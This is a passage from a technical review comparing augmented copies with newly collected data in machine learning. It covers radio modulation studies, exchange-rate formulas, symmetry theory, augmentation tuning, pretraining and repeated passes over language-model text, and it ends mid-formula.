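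These fits are also log-linear, but they disagree with the earlier ones. The 2020 line reaches 90% at 2.0 million captured examples and 4.8 million in the matched set, a value of 0.41. The estimated requirement for captured data more than doubled, even though the task and method were the same. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship depends heavily on which dataset sizes are included. Clark and Michaels noticed that their line missed in the same direction at both ends of the data, a sign that it would underestimate the data needed for high accuracy.

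They wanted a quantity that follows a straight line more closely than accuracy does, so they borrowed three scores for predicting how well a trained network will transfer to a new dataset. Negative conditional entropy (NCE) measures how uncertain the true label remains once the network's answer is known. LEEP makes a similar measurement from the probabilities the network assigns to all the classes. LogME measures how well a simple linear model could predict the labels from the network's outputs.

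To forecast with one of these scores, a team trains networks on several amounts of data, scores each one on the test recordings and fits a line against the logarithm of the dataset size. It then needs to know what an almost perfect network would score. Clark and Michaels found this by taking the true labels and adding just enough random noise to make about one answer in 100,000 wrong. The point where the line reaches that score is the forecast. For ten classes of captured data, the results were:

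| Score used for the forecast | Captured examples needed per class |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34 million |
| LEEP | 430 million |
| NCE | 514 million |
| LogME | 1.6 billion trillion |

Clark and Michaels treat NCE as a probable underestimate and LogME as a probable overestimate. They recommend that a team with little data use the midpoint of the two on a logarithmic scale, which for the table is about 900 trillion examples per class. At their assumed recording speed, 514 million would take 33 years of continuous capture, and the midpoint would take about 59 million years. They advise improving the network and its training before starting a collection on that scale.

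They also compared forecasts from small amounts of data with forecasts from all of it. The reference values were also extrapolations, because no one had collected enough recordings to check them. The test shows which scores give stable forecasts, but not whether any of the forecasts is right.

The relative value of an augmented example also remains uncertain. By NCE, reaching the target would take 337 million augmented examples or 514 million captured ones, so an augmented example would be worth 1.5 captured ones. By LEEP, it would be worth 1.8. Estimates for the ten-class problem therefore range from 0.4 to 1.8, but all those above 1 come from targets far beyond the measured range. The estimates from within that range, roughly 0.4, are better for planning.

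### Radio studies from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have tested the two conclusions that depend least on extrapolation. The first is that models trained on simulated signals perform poorly on real ones, and the second is that augmented copies should mimic the distortions found in the field.

Networks trained on simulated radio signals still perform worse on real ones. Joly, Cardoso and Gorce (2026), in *CorteXforge*, trained a network on RadioML2018, a widely used simulated dataset with 24 modulations, and tested it on signals that real radios exchanged in a shielded room. Accuracy fell from 61.4% on simulated signals to 23.2% on real ones. Accuracy on the real signals did not clearly improve with signal strength, so noise alone cannot explain the drop. The room had almost no outside interference, and a busy city band would probably be harder. In *RF-Analyzer* (2026), a model trained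 only on simulated spectrograms (pictures of a signal's frequencies over time) scored 4 out of 5 on a live recording of a strong mobile-phone signal, but 2 out of 5 in the crowded 2.4 GHz band.

Transformations can close much of this gap in favourable conditions. Bundscherer, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Operating Mode Classification of Real-World Amateur Radio Transmissions*, generated 98 kinds of amateur radio signal in software, three minutes of each, and never transmitted any of them for training. They trained an image network on spectrograms, with fresh random changes of loudness, frequency and noise and with added interfering tones. For the test, they transmitted new signals across a city to two receivers about a kilometre away, neither of which had a clear view of the transmitter. Removing one kind of alteration at a time gave these accuracies:

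| Alterations during training | Receiver 1 | Receiver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| All | 84.1% | 79.7% |
| All except noise | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| All except frequency shifts | 83.4% | 42.5% |
| All except loudness | 78.9% | 58.1% |
| All except interfering tones | 80.7% | 74.4% |

The row for frequency shifts most clearly supports matching augmented copies to field conditions. Over four hours, the first receiver drifted by at most 14 Hz and the second by up to 160 Hz. Training with frequency shifts added 37 points for the second receiver but made little difference for the first. The augmentation ranges were guesses, as in Clark and colleagues' assumed copies, but they were wide enough to include the conditions at the receivers. The frequency shifts, for example, went up to 500 Hz in either direction.

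This result contradicts the 2020 study less than it appears to. The received signals were strong, at 31 to 35 dB, while most of Clark and colleagues' recordings were below 20 dB. The network also processed two seconds of each signal instead of a fraction of a second, and it had been pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Bundscherer and colleagues did not train a network on captured signals, so their experiment cannot show how many recordings the alterations replaced.

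Clark and colleagues did not simulate the path between the radios in their augmented copies, and listed it as future work. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025), a tutorial on recognising individual transmitters, recommends adding it. The team records each device from less than a metre away, where the signal is clean, and then uses software to add reflections, movement and noise. The copies keep the real flaws of the hardware, and the simulation adds conditions that would take much longer to record. How well the method works depends on how closely the simulated paths match the real ones.

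Other recent work supports the finding that copies help when examples are scarce. In *Deep Learning for Multi-Antenna Modulation Recognition of Radio Signals* (2026), adding flipped copies of the signals raised accuracy from 40% to 82% in a test with few training examples, although flipping helped only when the signal was at least 5 dB above the noise. In *LLM-AUG* (2026), Gajjar, Tiwari and colleagues report that examples generated by a language model brought a classifier close to its full-data accuracy with about 15% of the labels. Their modulation tests used a simulated dataset, where additional examples cost almost nothing, so the tests provide little evidence about the cost of a longer capture.

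In *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar*, Huang, Prabhakara and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 24 hours of radar recordings, made on foot and by bicycle, to predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. They tested it in places that were not in the training data. A tenfold increase in training data lowered the loss by about 20%, and training without augmentation raised it by 5.9%.

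These two figures give an estimated exchange rate between augmentation and real data. A 20% drop per tenfold increase in data corresponds to a power law with an exponent of 0.097 and no floor, so the rate is 1.059^(1/0.097), or about 1.8. With augmentation, the network would have needed about 13 hours of recordings to match its unaugmented result on 24 hours. The uncertainty in the 5.9% alone gives a range of 1.6 to 2.0. About two thirds of the benefit came from rescaling distances and speeds, and the rest from simple changes such as mirroring left and right.

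Huang and colleagues also tried to forecast when more radar data would stop helping. They extended the trend to the lowest loss they thought possible, which they estimated by training a small network on the test set. This gave about 100 times their dataset of a million recordings, or 3,000 hours. A second method, based on how many examples image networks see before they stop improving, gave 10 to 1,000 times, or 300 to 30,000 hours.

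## Choosing transformations that can stand in for new observations

Some of the alterations described so far helped the model as much as tens of thousands of extra photographs, and others made it worse. Knowing why altered copies help makes it easier to predict which effect a new transformation will have.

### Three ways a copy can help

Training on altered copies of a photograph teaches a network that a nuisance variable, such as the tilt of the camera, does not affect the label. It also makes the network depend less on the light and framing of the original. New copies also make training more random, which can act as regularisation (anything that discourages a network from memorising its training set).

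Data augmentation can do more than teach a network to ignore a nuisance variable. Geiping and colleagues built three variants of ResNet-18 that always give the same answer for a picture and its mirror image. One averages its predictions for the two versions, one uses a fixed rule to pick a single version, and one restricts the filters inside the network. With small and medium-sized training sets, an ordinary network trained on randomly mirrored pictures beat all three, though the variants caught up as the number of photographs grew. Because the variants already ignored the difference between left and right, mirroring must help in some other way too, at least when data is scarce.

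*Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) found a similar pattern on QM9, a dataset of small molecules with calculated properties. Networks with built-in rotational symmetry improved faster as the data grew, but networks trained on randomly rotated molecules were sometimes more accurate with little data.

Geiping and colleagues also tested transformations unrelated to the task. They took one photograph from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and made each photograph its own class by rotating it to many angles. The network had to recognise the photographs at angles missing from the training set. Mirrored and cropped copies of the training images looked like nothing in the test set, because rotating a picture never mirrors or crops it. Mirroring still helped, and cropping, which can produce many more versions, helped a great deal. A dataset made from ten photographs is an extreme case,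 but the result is hard to explain if copies help only by imitating the target conditions.

### How much of the benefit is randomness?

At each training step, the program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would lower the loss on the current batch. Geiping and colleagues measured how much gradients varied from batch to batch. Without augmentation, gradients varied more at the start of training, but the variation collapsed as the network overfitted. With freshly augmented copies, the variation lasted until the end of training.

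They also measured flatness, which is how far they could move a trained network's parameters in random directions before its loss on unaltered images reached 1. Researchers associate flat solutions with better results on new data. The table shows both measurements for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Copies used in training | Crops and mirroring: gradient noise | Flatness | TrivialAugment with crops and mirroring: gradient noise | Flatness |
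|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 11.4 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Fresh copies | 24.7 | 16.3 | 31.3 | 20.1 |
| Fresh copies, several of each picture per batch | 15.7 | 11.9 | 25.5 | 16.1 |
| Four stored copies | 13.6 | 10.1 | 22.7 | 16.3 |
| Four stored copies, all in the same batch | 10.3 | 8.2 | 14.1 | 10.4 |

Fresh copies gave the noisiest gradients and the flattest solutions. Four stored copies with crops and mirroring left the noise almost unchanged, and the solution was slightly less flat than without augmentation. Yet on CINIC-10, a stored set of this kind was as useful as nearly three times the real data, so most of that gain must have come from something other than randomness.

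Fort and colleagues found that their networks improved when each batch held several copies of an image. This also makes the gradients less noisy, so they conclude that randomness from augmentation harms accuracy on new images, unlike the randomness from drawing different images for each batch. Flatness may accompany a good augmentation without causing much of its benefit. Flatness also rises with more real photographs, and Geiping and colleagues found that the differences between augmentations shrank as it rose, so any regularising effect matters less for a large base set.

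### What averaging gains and what it costs

The averaging effect has the clearest theory. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, study transformations that form a group, such as the four quarter-turns of a square, where any two moves combine into another and every move has a reverse. Let f(x) be anything that training calculates from an example x, such as its gradient, and let f̄(x) be the average of f over all the transformed versions of x. If the transformed versions are as common in the world as the originals, averaging leaves the mean of f unchanged and lowers its variance:

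variance of f̄ = variance of f − average variance of f among the versions of one example

Training then receives the same signal with less noise. The gain is large if the versions of an example produce very different gradients, and zero if they produce the same one. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues estimated the true values behind lists of 100 noisy numbers, where the true values read the same forwards and backwards. Adding a reversed copy of each list halved the squared error, because the copy supplied a second measurement of every value.

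Real photographs rarely meet the condition exactly. A photograph turned by 30 degrees is less common than a level one, for example. Chen and colleagues show that averaging still reduces the variance in such cases but adds a bias, which more data does not remove. Suppose a team estimates a number from n examples with a squared error of 1/n, and copies halve this error but shift the answer by b. The squared error with copies is

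0.5/n + b²

Copies therefore help only while n, the number of examples in the base set, is below 0.5/b², where b is the shift. The limit is 1,250 examples for a shift of 0.02 and 5,000 for a shift of 0.01. This is why strongly distorted copies can help a small base set but hurt a large one.

Large real datasets also provide some of the benefit of transformed copies. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) trained networks to add fine detail to coarse pictures of turbulent flow and measured how far each network's output was from rotating along with its input. This error shrank as the number of training samples grew, even without rotated copies, because turbulent flow contains similar structures at many angles. The effect was weaker near a wall, presumably because the wall gives the flow a preferred direction.

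### The most that a symmetry can be worth

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculated how much data a symmetry can save in kernel regression, which predicts a value for a new input from the values of similar training examples. If the correct value never changes under a finite group of transformations and the model has this symmetry built in, each example counts as as many examples as there are transformations in the group, including the one that changes nothing. Mirroring therefore doubles the effective amount of data, quarter-turns multiply it by four, and the two together by eight.

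Geiping and colleagues measured a rate of 1.88 for mirroring, which is close to this limit of 2. Randomly turning photographs upside down had a rate of only 1.25, because real photographs are rarely upside down.

A continuous group of transformations, such as rotation by any angle, can also make the error fall faster as the training set grows. With n training examples, the squared error falls in proportion to n^(−s/(s + d/2)), where s measures how smoothly the correct value changes and d is the number of dimensions along which it can vary. For a quantity that varies with both latitude and longitude on a globe, d is 2. If s is also 2, the squared error falls as n^(−0.67), so cutting it to a tenth takes about 32 times the data. If the quantity depends only on latitude, d is 1 and the squared error falls as n^(−0.8), so the same cut takes about 18 times the data.

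These gains are the best case. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that for a finite group, the gain approaches the number of transformations only as the dataset becomes very large. In practice, the benefit of augmentation tends to shrink as the dataset grows, because the theory assumes exact symmetries and most transformations of photographs are only approximate ones.

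Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tried to measure the gain in small neural networks that classified points in a ring. The labels alternate around the ring, so turning it by one full repeat leaves every label correct. Adly varied the number of repeats from 1 to 12 and looked for the smallest training set on which at least three of five networks reached 80% accuracy. The advantage of built-in symmetry grew with the number of repeats, roughly as the theory predicts, but the more cautious of two error estimates was also consistent with no growth. A rerun with more closely spaced dataset sizes was inconclusive.

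Networks with the wrong symmetry, which averaged over rotations of 0.7 times the correct angle, did worse than networks with no symmetry. A team that adds a transformation without checking that it preserves the label risks a similar drop in performance.

Adly also trained ordinary networks on every rotated version of each point. These networks could not reach the target in some cases where networks with built-in symmetry did. Averaging the ordinary networks' predictions over the rotated versions of each test point made them match the networks with built-in symmetry. This was almost guaranteed, because Adly had averaged the outputs in the same way during training.

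For larger networks the evidence is mixed. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) cites one study in which large models trained with augmentation matched models with built-in symmetry on spherical images, and another in which models with built-in symmetry performed better at every computing budget. A team whose data has an exact symmetry can first train an ordinary network on transformed copies of the data and average its predictions over several transformed versions of each test input, then try a network with the symmetry built in if the result isn't good enough.

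### Why the value of copies runs out

A short formula shows how related copies lose their value. Suppose a team wants to estimate an average from n photographs and makes k versions of each. Let ρ be the correlation between two versions of the same photograph, which is 0 if they are as unrelated as two new photographs and 1 if they are identical. All the versions together are worth

n·k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

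independent examples. To derive this, give a single measurement a variance of 1. The average of k related measurements then has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, and averaging over n photographs divides that by n. N independent examples would give a variance of 1/N, and setting the two equal gives the formula for N. The table shows the result for each original photograph.

| Versions of each photograph, k | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
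|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 4 | 2 |

If ρ is 0.25, four versions of an original are worth 2.3 independent examples, and no number of versions is worth more than 1/ρ, or 4. When versions are chosen at random, ρ is the share of the total variance that remains after averaging over versions in Chen and colleagues' equation. This remaining variance comes from differences between originals, so only new originals reduce it.

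The formula holds for estimating a mean but is only an analogy for training a network, which learns a whole rule instead of one number. The formula also assumes undistorted copies, so it never predicts that augmentation will do harm. Nor does it closely fit real measurements. ρ should stay the same as copies are added, but it would have to be 0.04, 0.12 and 0.16 to match the exchange rates that Geiping and colleagues measured for two, four and eight cropped and mirrored copies, respectively.

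### Listing the nuisance variables and measuring them

The practical work starts with a list of the nuisance variables in the target conditions. For each one, the team notes how much it varies in use and whether software can imitate it. As an invented example, a team building a phone app that spots diseased leaves might write this list:

| What varies | How to measure it | Transformation | What the copies lack |
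|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of the leaf | Angles in 200 users' photographs | Rotation | The underside of the leaf |
| Brightness | A grey card photographed from morning to dusk | Lighter and darker copies | Glare and hard shadows |
| Colour of the light | The same grey card | Small colour shifts, because yellowing is a symptom | Light from two sources at once |
| Camera shake | Sharpness of edges in users' photographs | Blur | Leaves moving in the wind |
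| Variety of the plant | Growers' records | None | Every variety missing from the base set |

The measurements should come from the target conditions, not the training set. In the radio study, copies based on distortions measured in the field worked better than copies based on plausible guesses. Measuring takes less work than collecting training data because nobody has to label the photographs. If all the training photographs were taken at noon but people use the app until dusk, the darker copies need to cover the range of light between noon and dusk.

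Variables often change together. Photographs taken at dusk are usually darker and more blurred, since the shutter stays open longer. An augmentation program that picks brightness and blur independently will make many dark, sharp pictures, which rarely occur in real data, and too few dark, blurred ones.

### Testing consistency and diversity

In *Affinity and Diversity*, Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020) measured two qualities of a transformation. To measure consistency, which they called affinity, they trained a model without augmentation and subtracted its accuracy on the original validation images from its accuracy on altered versions of them. A score of −15 means that the alteration lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points. To measure diversity, they trained a model with the transformation and recorded its final training loss, reasoning that more varied data is harder to fit.

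Across 204 transformations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, neither consistency nor diversity alone predicted test accuracy. More consistent transformations did better at a given level of diversity, and more diverse ones generally did better at a given level of consistency. Some transformations were useful despite very low consistency. Rotating half the pictures by 45 degrees, or blanking out a square 16 pixels wide, had a consistency score below −15 on CIFAR-10, yet training with either raised test accuracy by more than 2 points from a baseline of 89.7%. As the share of pictures rotated by 60 degrees increased from 10% to 90%, consistency fell steadily, but test accuracy was highest somewhere in the middle.

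Testing consistency takes little compute because one model trained without augmentation can be used to score every candidate transformation. Measuring diversity requires a full training run for each candidate, which is as much work as measuring test accuracy. A team with only a few candidates can skip the diversity score and compare the trained models' test accuracy. An estimate of how many different versions of an example each transformation can produce is a rough substitute for the diversity score.

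A low consistency score can mean that the transformation destroys the label, or only that the model was not trained on similar images. To find out which, the team can ask someone to label a hundred altered copies without seeing the originals. If that person makes many more mistakes than on unaltered images, the transformation is too strong. The validation images should come from the target conditions, because the score measures how much the copies resemble those images.

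*DivAug* (2021), which measured diversity differently, also found that it tends to rise as consistency falls, and suggested that the best policies balance the two. Geiping and colleagues cite contrary work by Marcu and Prugel-Bennett (2022), who found that how much a transformation deforms the data does not measure its value. The scores are therefore better for spotting suspicious transformations than for ranking good ones.

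### Tuning strength to the length of training

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) reach a similar compromise from theory in *The geometry of invariant learning*. They derive an upper limit on the gap between training and test error and relate this limit to the greatest distance a transformation can move an input. If the transformation moves inputs only slightly, the model can still memorise individual examples, but if it moves them a long way, the training data no longer resembles the real data. Moderate strengths give the best balance, and experiments with small rotations and shifts of handwritten digits and clothing pictures supported the theory. The theory doesn't give the best strength for a new dataset, so a team still has to find it by trial.

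The best augmentation strength also depends on how long the network trains. In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, Chou (2026) trained the same small Vision Transformer 522 times on ImageNet with random crops of different strengths. A crop that may shrink to 2.5% of the picture alters it much more than one that always keeps at least 25%. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs per setting, for PyTorch's standard crop.

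| Training length | Smallest crop 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 epochs | 67.08 | 67.35 | 68.26 | 69.67 |
| 60 epochs | 74.35 | 74.77 | 74.86 | 75.55 |
| 90 epochs | 76.81 | 76.92 | 77.21 | 77.16 |
| 150 epochs | 78.58 | 78.64 | 78.75 | 78.43 |
| 300 epochs | 79.80 | 79.73 | 79.62 | 78.86 |

With 30 epochs, the strongest crops scored 2.6 points lower than the mildest. With 300 epochs, the strongest crops scored highest, almost a point above the mildest. A team that copies a setting from a paper with long training runs but trains only briefly can lose more points than many augmentations add.

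Chou found that about the smallest 5% of crops largely determine the strength of the augmentation, so the same setting can produce different strengths in different software. TensorFlow produces small crops more often than PyTorch. With a minimum crop size of 5% and 30 epochs of training, accuracy was 65.55% with TensorFlow and 67.35% with PyTorch. When the strength did not suit the training length, accuracy fell less if small crops became gradually rarer than if crop sizes stopped at a fixed minimum.

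The link between augmentation strength and training length also held with a second optimiser, the rule that uses gradients to update a network's parameters. However, Chou tested only one network design on one dataset, and the explanation is a guess. Strong augmentation may delay the point at which a network starts to memorise its examples, which helps only if training lasts long enough to reach that point.

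A team should therefore fix the training length first, then try about five augmentation strengths, including none, with several runs of each, and choose the one that scores best on real validation examples. It should tune the strength again if it later changes the training length or adds a lot of real data.

Switching augmentation off partway through training may also help. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues turned every CIFAR-10 picture upside down throughout training, which lowered test accuracy by almost 50% compared with no augmentation. When they did this for only the first third of training, the network was slightly more accurate than one trained without augmentation. The best time to switch augmentation off was not always near the end of training.

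### Signs that augmentation is too strong

Altered copies are harder to fit than the originals, so a training loss above the validation loss doesn't by itself indicate a problem. The loss on unaltered training examples is a better check. If both this loss and the validation loss stay high, the network is failing to learn even from the real examples. Either the augmentation is too strong or the training is too short, and doubling the training length can help show which. If the validation score then rises a lot, the network needed more time.

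A jump in accuracy soon after augmentation is switched off suggests that the augmented copies were too distorted, although Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that some of the gain can also come from the variety that unaltered images add. An exchange rate that falls below 1 as the base set grows is another sign of too much distortion. Class-by-class results can also reveal harm to individual classes that an average hides.

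### What only new observations can supply

If the original data lacks a class or subject, as the hundred dog photographs lacked a greyhound, a team usually has to collect it. Augmented copies also keep the flaws of the device that recorded the originals. Software can imitate a second camera only after someone has used pictures from it to measure how it differs. A team also cannot imitate a distortion it has not noticed. For example, training on mirrored and cropped clean photographs did not prepare Geiping and colleagues' networks for noisy or blurred ones.

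Augmentation also carries over mistakes in the base set, so ten augmented copies of a mislabelled leaf add ten wrong examples. If most of the diseased leaves were photographed on one grower's grey bench, rotating and brightening the images will not remove the bench. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues warn that augmentation may amplify such biases, though they did not test this.

To see what is missing, the team can review the model's errors on real validation examples from the target conditions. For each error, it checks whether any transformation on its list could have produced a similar example from the training data. If so, that transformation may need a wider range or a different strength. If the error involves an unfamiliar variety, a new phone or a shadow that no transformation on the list can produce, the team knows what to photograph next.

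## Pretrained models and very large datasets

Most of the networks described so far started from random parameters. A team short of labelled data can often start instead from a model pretrained on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on the team's own labelled examples. Pretraining has already exposed the model to many kinds of lighting, background and viewpoint, so adding altered copies of the team's examples may help less.

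### How pretraining shifts the learning curve

Pretraining usually lowers the learning curve. As an invented example, suppose the exponent c is 0.3 and pretraining halves the error above the floor at every dataset size. Halving that error without pretraining would take about ten times the labelled data. Now suppose an augmentation removes a fifth of the remaining error above the floor, lowering it from 20% to 16% without pretraining and from 10% to 8% with it. The exchange rate is 2.1 in both cases, but with pretraining the gain in percentage points is half as large and harder to distinguish from variation between runs. If the augmentation also removes a smaller share of a pretrained model's error, the exchange rate falls too.

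*Adapting a Vision Foundation Model for Fracture Characterization in Acoustic Image Logs* (2026) measured part of such a shift on images of borehole walls. With 40 labelled images, the pretrained model DINOv3 outlined fractures with an overlap score of 0.571, where 1 is perfect. The best of three networks trained from scratch scored 0.545 with 80 images, so pretraining more than made up for having half as many labels. The advantage was less reliable with very few images. In locating fractures caused by drilling, one network trained from scratch did better than DINOv3 with five images, and two did better with ten.

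In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of square patches, from scratch on about 3,000 photographs of pets. They tried eight augmentation settings and schedules of up to 300,000 epochs, but no network came near the accuracy of a fine-tuned one. On about 30,000 satellite images, networks trained from scratch came close to the fine-tuned accuracy but did not match it, even with an extensive search and a hundred times the computation.

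The benefit of pretraining tends to shrink as labelled data grows. *Tab2Visual* (2025), which turns rows of a table into pictures for an image network, reports that pretraining improved a standard ranking score by an average of 7.5% on smaller datasets and about 1% on larger ones. Pretraining can also fail to help. In *OCT Data is All You Need* (2025), a vision transformer trained from scratch on about 400 eye scans reached 60.4% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for a pretrained one. With more than 2,000 scans, both reached about 91%. A team should therefore measure how the accuracy of the pretrained model it plans to use changes with the amount of labelled data, without augmentation.

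### Augmenting while fine-tuning

In *PhaseCLIP*, Catal, Gumus and Ünlü (2026) adapted CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with captions, to recognise scenes in satellite and aerial images. They trained only 1.3% of its parameters, with and without augmentation, using six different numbers of labelled images per class. Augmentation helped most with the fewest labels and made almost no difference with the most.

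*Improving Automated Feedback Systems for Tutor Training in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2025) reports the same pattern in text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on sets of 13, 26 or 65 labelled examples, which GPT-4o had expanded to as many as 520. The added examples helped with the two smaller sets but brought minimal gains with the set of 65.

Evidence of a benefit is stronger in speech recognition. Rahman (2026), in *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR*, fine-tuned a small version of the speech recogniser Whisper on 113 hours of Pashto, a language missing from its pretraining data. Randomly changing the speed of the recordings and adding noise cut the word error rate from 34.4% to 27.1%. Each figure comes from one run, and there is no learning curve to show how many more hours of real speech would have given the same gain. Rahman could have compared augmentation with more real speech directly,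 because the public collection held about 960 hours of validated recordings.

In other experiments, augmentation gave no gain or lowered performance. Steiner and colleagues found that it did not help when they fine-tuned their pretrained vision transformers. In *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026), augmentation stronger than slight brightness changes and image inversion lowered performance during fine-tuning, although pretraining had used strong crops, blur and contrast changes. Generated examples gave pretrained object detectors gains of only about 1% in *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026). In *Optimizing Small Transformer-Based Language Models for Multi-Label Sentiment Analysis in Short Texts* (2025), generated examples improved small language models but hurt the largest one.

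Much of the disagreement probably arises because augmentation helps more when labels are very scarce, as in the satellite scenes, and when pretraining left out something important, as with Pashto. No experiment here varied both label scarcity and pretraining coverage. A team that fine-tunes a model should start with much milder augmentation than is usual for training from scratch, and always include a run without augmentation.

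### Vision transformers and 300 million photographs

Augmentation can also matter during pretraining, where datasets contain millions of images. Steiner and colleagues compared it with adding more data, and released more than 50,000 trained models. They pretrained networks of several sizes on ImageNet-1k, which has 1.3 million photographs, and on ImageNet-21k, which has about 13 million. For each network they tried 28 recipes, which combined seven strengths of augmentation, two levels of weight decay, and the use or omission of regularisation that randomly switches off parts of the network. Every recipe included random crops and mirroring, so the study measured the value of augmentation beyond these two.

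They trained the networks for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k and for 30 or 300 epochs on ImageNet-21k. Thirty epochs on ImageNet-21k take about as much computation as 300 on ImageNet-1k. They then fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet-1k and compared them with published results for the same designs pretrained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images.

| Network | ImageNet-1k, 300 epochs | ImageNet-21k, 30 epochs | ImageNet-21k, 300 epochs | JFT-300M |
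|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32, 86 million parameters | 76.6% | 78.7% | 83.6% | 80.7% |
| B/16, 86 million parameters, smaller patches | 81.6% | 83.5% | 86.2% | 84.2% |
| L/16, 307 million parameters | 77.2% | 84.5% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

With enough computation and the right recipe, training on 13 million photographs therefore matched or beat training on about 25 times as many. The paper's more cautious main claim is that good augmentation and regularisation are worth roughly a tenfold increase in data, based on comparing ImageNet-1k models trained with these techniques to ImageNet-21k models trained without them.

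The comparison with JFT-300M favours augmentation in one respect, because the JFT-300M results came from an earlier paper that did not use these augmentation and regularisation recipes. Steiner and colleagues say that longer, augmented training on JFT-300M might raise its scores too. The comparison therefore shows what a careful recipe can do with less data, but not the best results possible with JFT-300M.

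The match with L/16 also depends on how the team chose its model. ImageNet-21k contains the ImageNet-1k training photographs, so large networks had memorised some of the images set aside for choosing between models. L/16 reached only 85.6% when the team chose with those images, but 87.1% when it used a separately collected set.

Augmentation also helped only with enough computation. On ImageNet-1k, almost every kind of augmentation or regularisation helped. On ImageNet-21k with 30 epochs, almost all of them hurt every network except the largest. With 300 epochs, augmentation helped more of the networks but still hurt the smaller ones. Chou similarly found that strong crops need long training.

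Steiner and colleagues tested pretrained networks on 19 tasks outside ImageNet, covering ordinary photographs, specialised images such as satellite pictures, and tasks such as judging distance. With equal computation, pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k was significantly better than pretraining on ImageNet-1k in all three groups, although the difference was less clear on ImageNet itself. They therefore advise choosing a model pretrained on more data over one pretrained with more augmentation when the two score about the same. They also warn that the tenfold figure cannot hold for arbitrarily small datasets. In an earlier experiment they cite, heavy augmentation improved a network trained on a tenth of ImageNet-1k but did not match the accuracy of training on all of it.

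### Self-supervised training without hand-designed alterations

Vision models can also learn from unlabelled images. One common kind of self-supervised training teaches a network to give similar outputs for several altered versions of the same image. Many researchers thought this required strong alterations. When random cropping with resizing was the only alteration, two early methods lost ImageNet accuracy: SimCLR dropped 28 points and BYOL dropped 13.

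Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, asked whether alterations help by teaching the network to ignore colour and blur, or simply by making the dataset larger. They trained DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, with four recipes on datasets of about 1 million, 14 million and 142 million images:

- The original recipe gives every crop of a picture its own random changes of colour, blur and so on.
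- The shared recipe gives all crops of a picture the same random changes. The network still trains on new versions of the picture, but nothing pushes it to treat differently coloured versions alike.
- The third recipe uses only random crops, resized to a fixed size.
- The fourth uses crops without random changes of scale.

All four also hid random patches of the pictures, so none was entirely free of augmentation. The team then trained a simple classifier on the outputs of each finished network. On ImageNet, the shared recipe trailed the original by 1.3 points with the smallest dataset, 1.0 with the middle one and 0.4 with the largest. The two recipes with only crops fell much further behind on the smallest dataset but nearly caught up on the largest:

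| Recipe, 142 million images | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on plant and animal species | Score for labelling every pixel of a scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 73.6% | 45.6 |
| Shared | 84.0% | 73.6% | 44.8 |
| Crops with resizing | 83.5% | 71.1% | 44.4 |
| Crops only | 83.4% | 71.4% | 43.5 |

Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that alterations mainly enlarge the dataset. The disappearing gap supports this, as does their finding that longer training on the smallest dataset hurt the networks trained without colour changes, a sign of overfitting. However, the test does not completely separate the two explanations, because the shared recipe reduced the networks' invariance to alterations without removing it. On a scale where 1 means identical outputs for every altered version of a picture, the original recipe scored 0.69, the shared recipe 0.64 and crops with resizing 0.58.

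That indifference can be harmful. On traffic signs, which were not used to tune DINOv2, the crops-only network reached 85.1%, compared with 80.3% for the original, perhaps because colour matters on a sign. On company logos, the original did better, reaching 80.1% compared with 76.9% for the crops-only network.

The settings mattered more than the augmentation. On the smallest dataset, the recipe with crops and resizing scored 49.6% with settings chosen for the larger datasets and 78.7% with settings chosen for that dataset. A team that used the same settings for every dataset would have concluded that strong augmentation was necessary.

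Like Steiner and colleagues, Moutakanni and colleagues found that larger networks need more augmentation. The two studies differ on training length. Steiner and colleagues found that strong augmentation hurt vision transformers in short training runs with labels, but Moutakanni and colleagues found that augmentation helped self-supervised training most in short runs. One possible reason is that augmentation is part of the task in self-supervised training, while in training with labels it only makes the task harder.

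### Passing over the same text again

Unlike image networks, most large language models until recently trained only once on each example. Repeating the text is the simplest substitute for collecting more. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested this by training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion.

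They fitted a formula for the amount of new text that would be equally useful. For E passes over U tokens, it is approximately

effective text = U · (1 + 15 · (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/15)))

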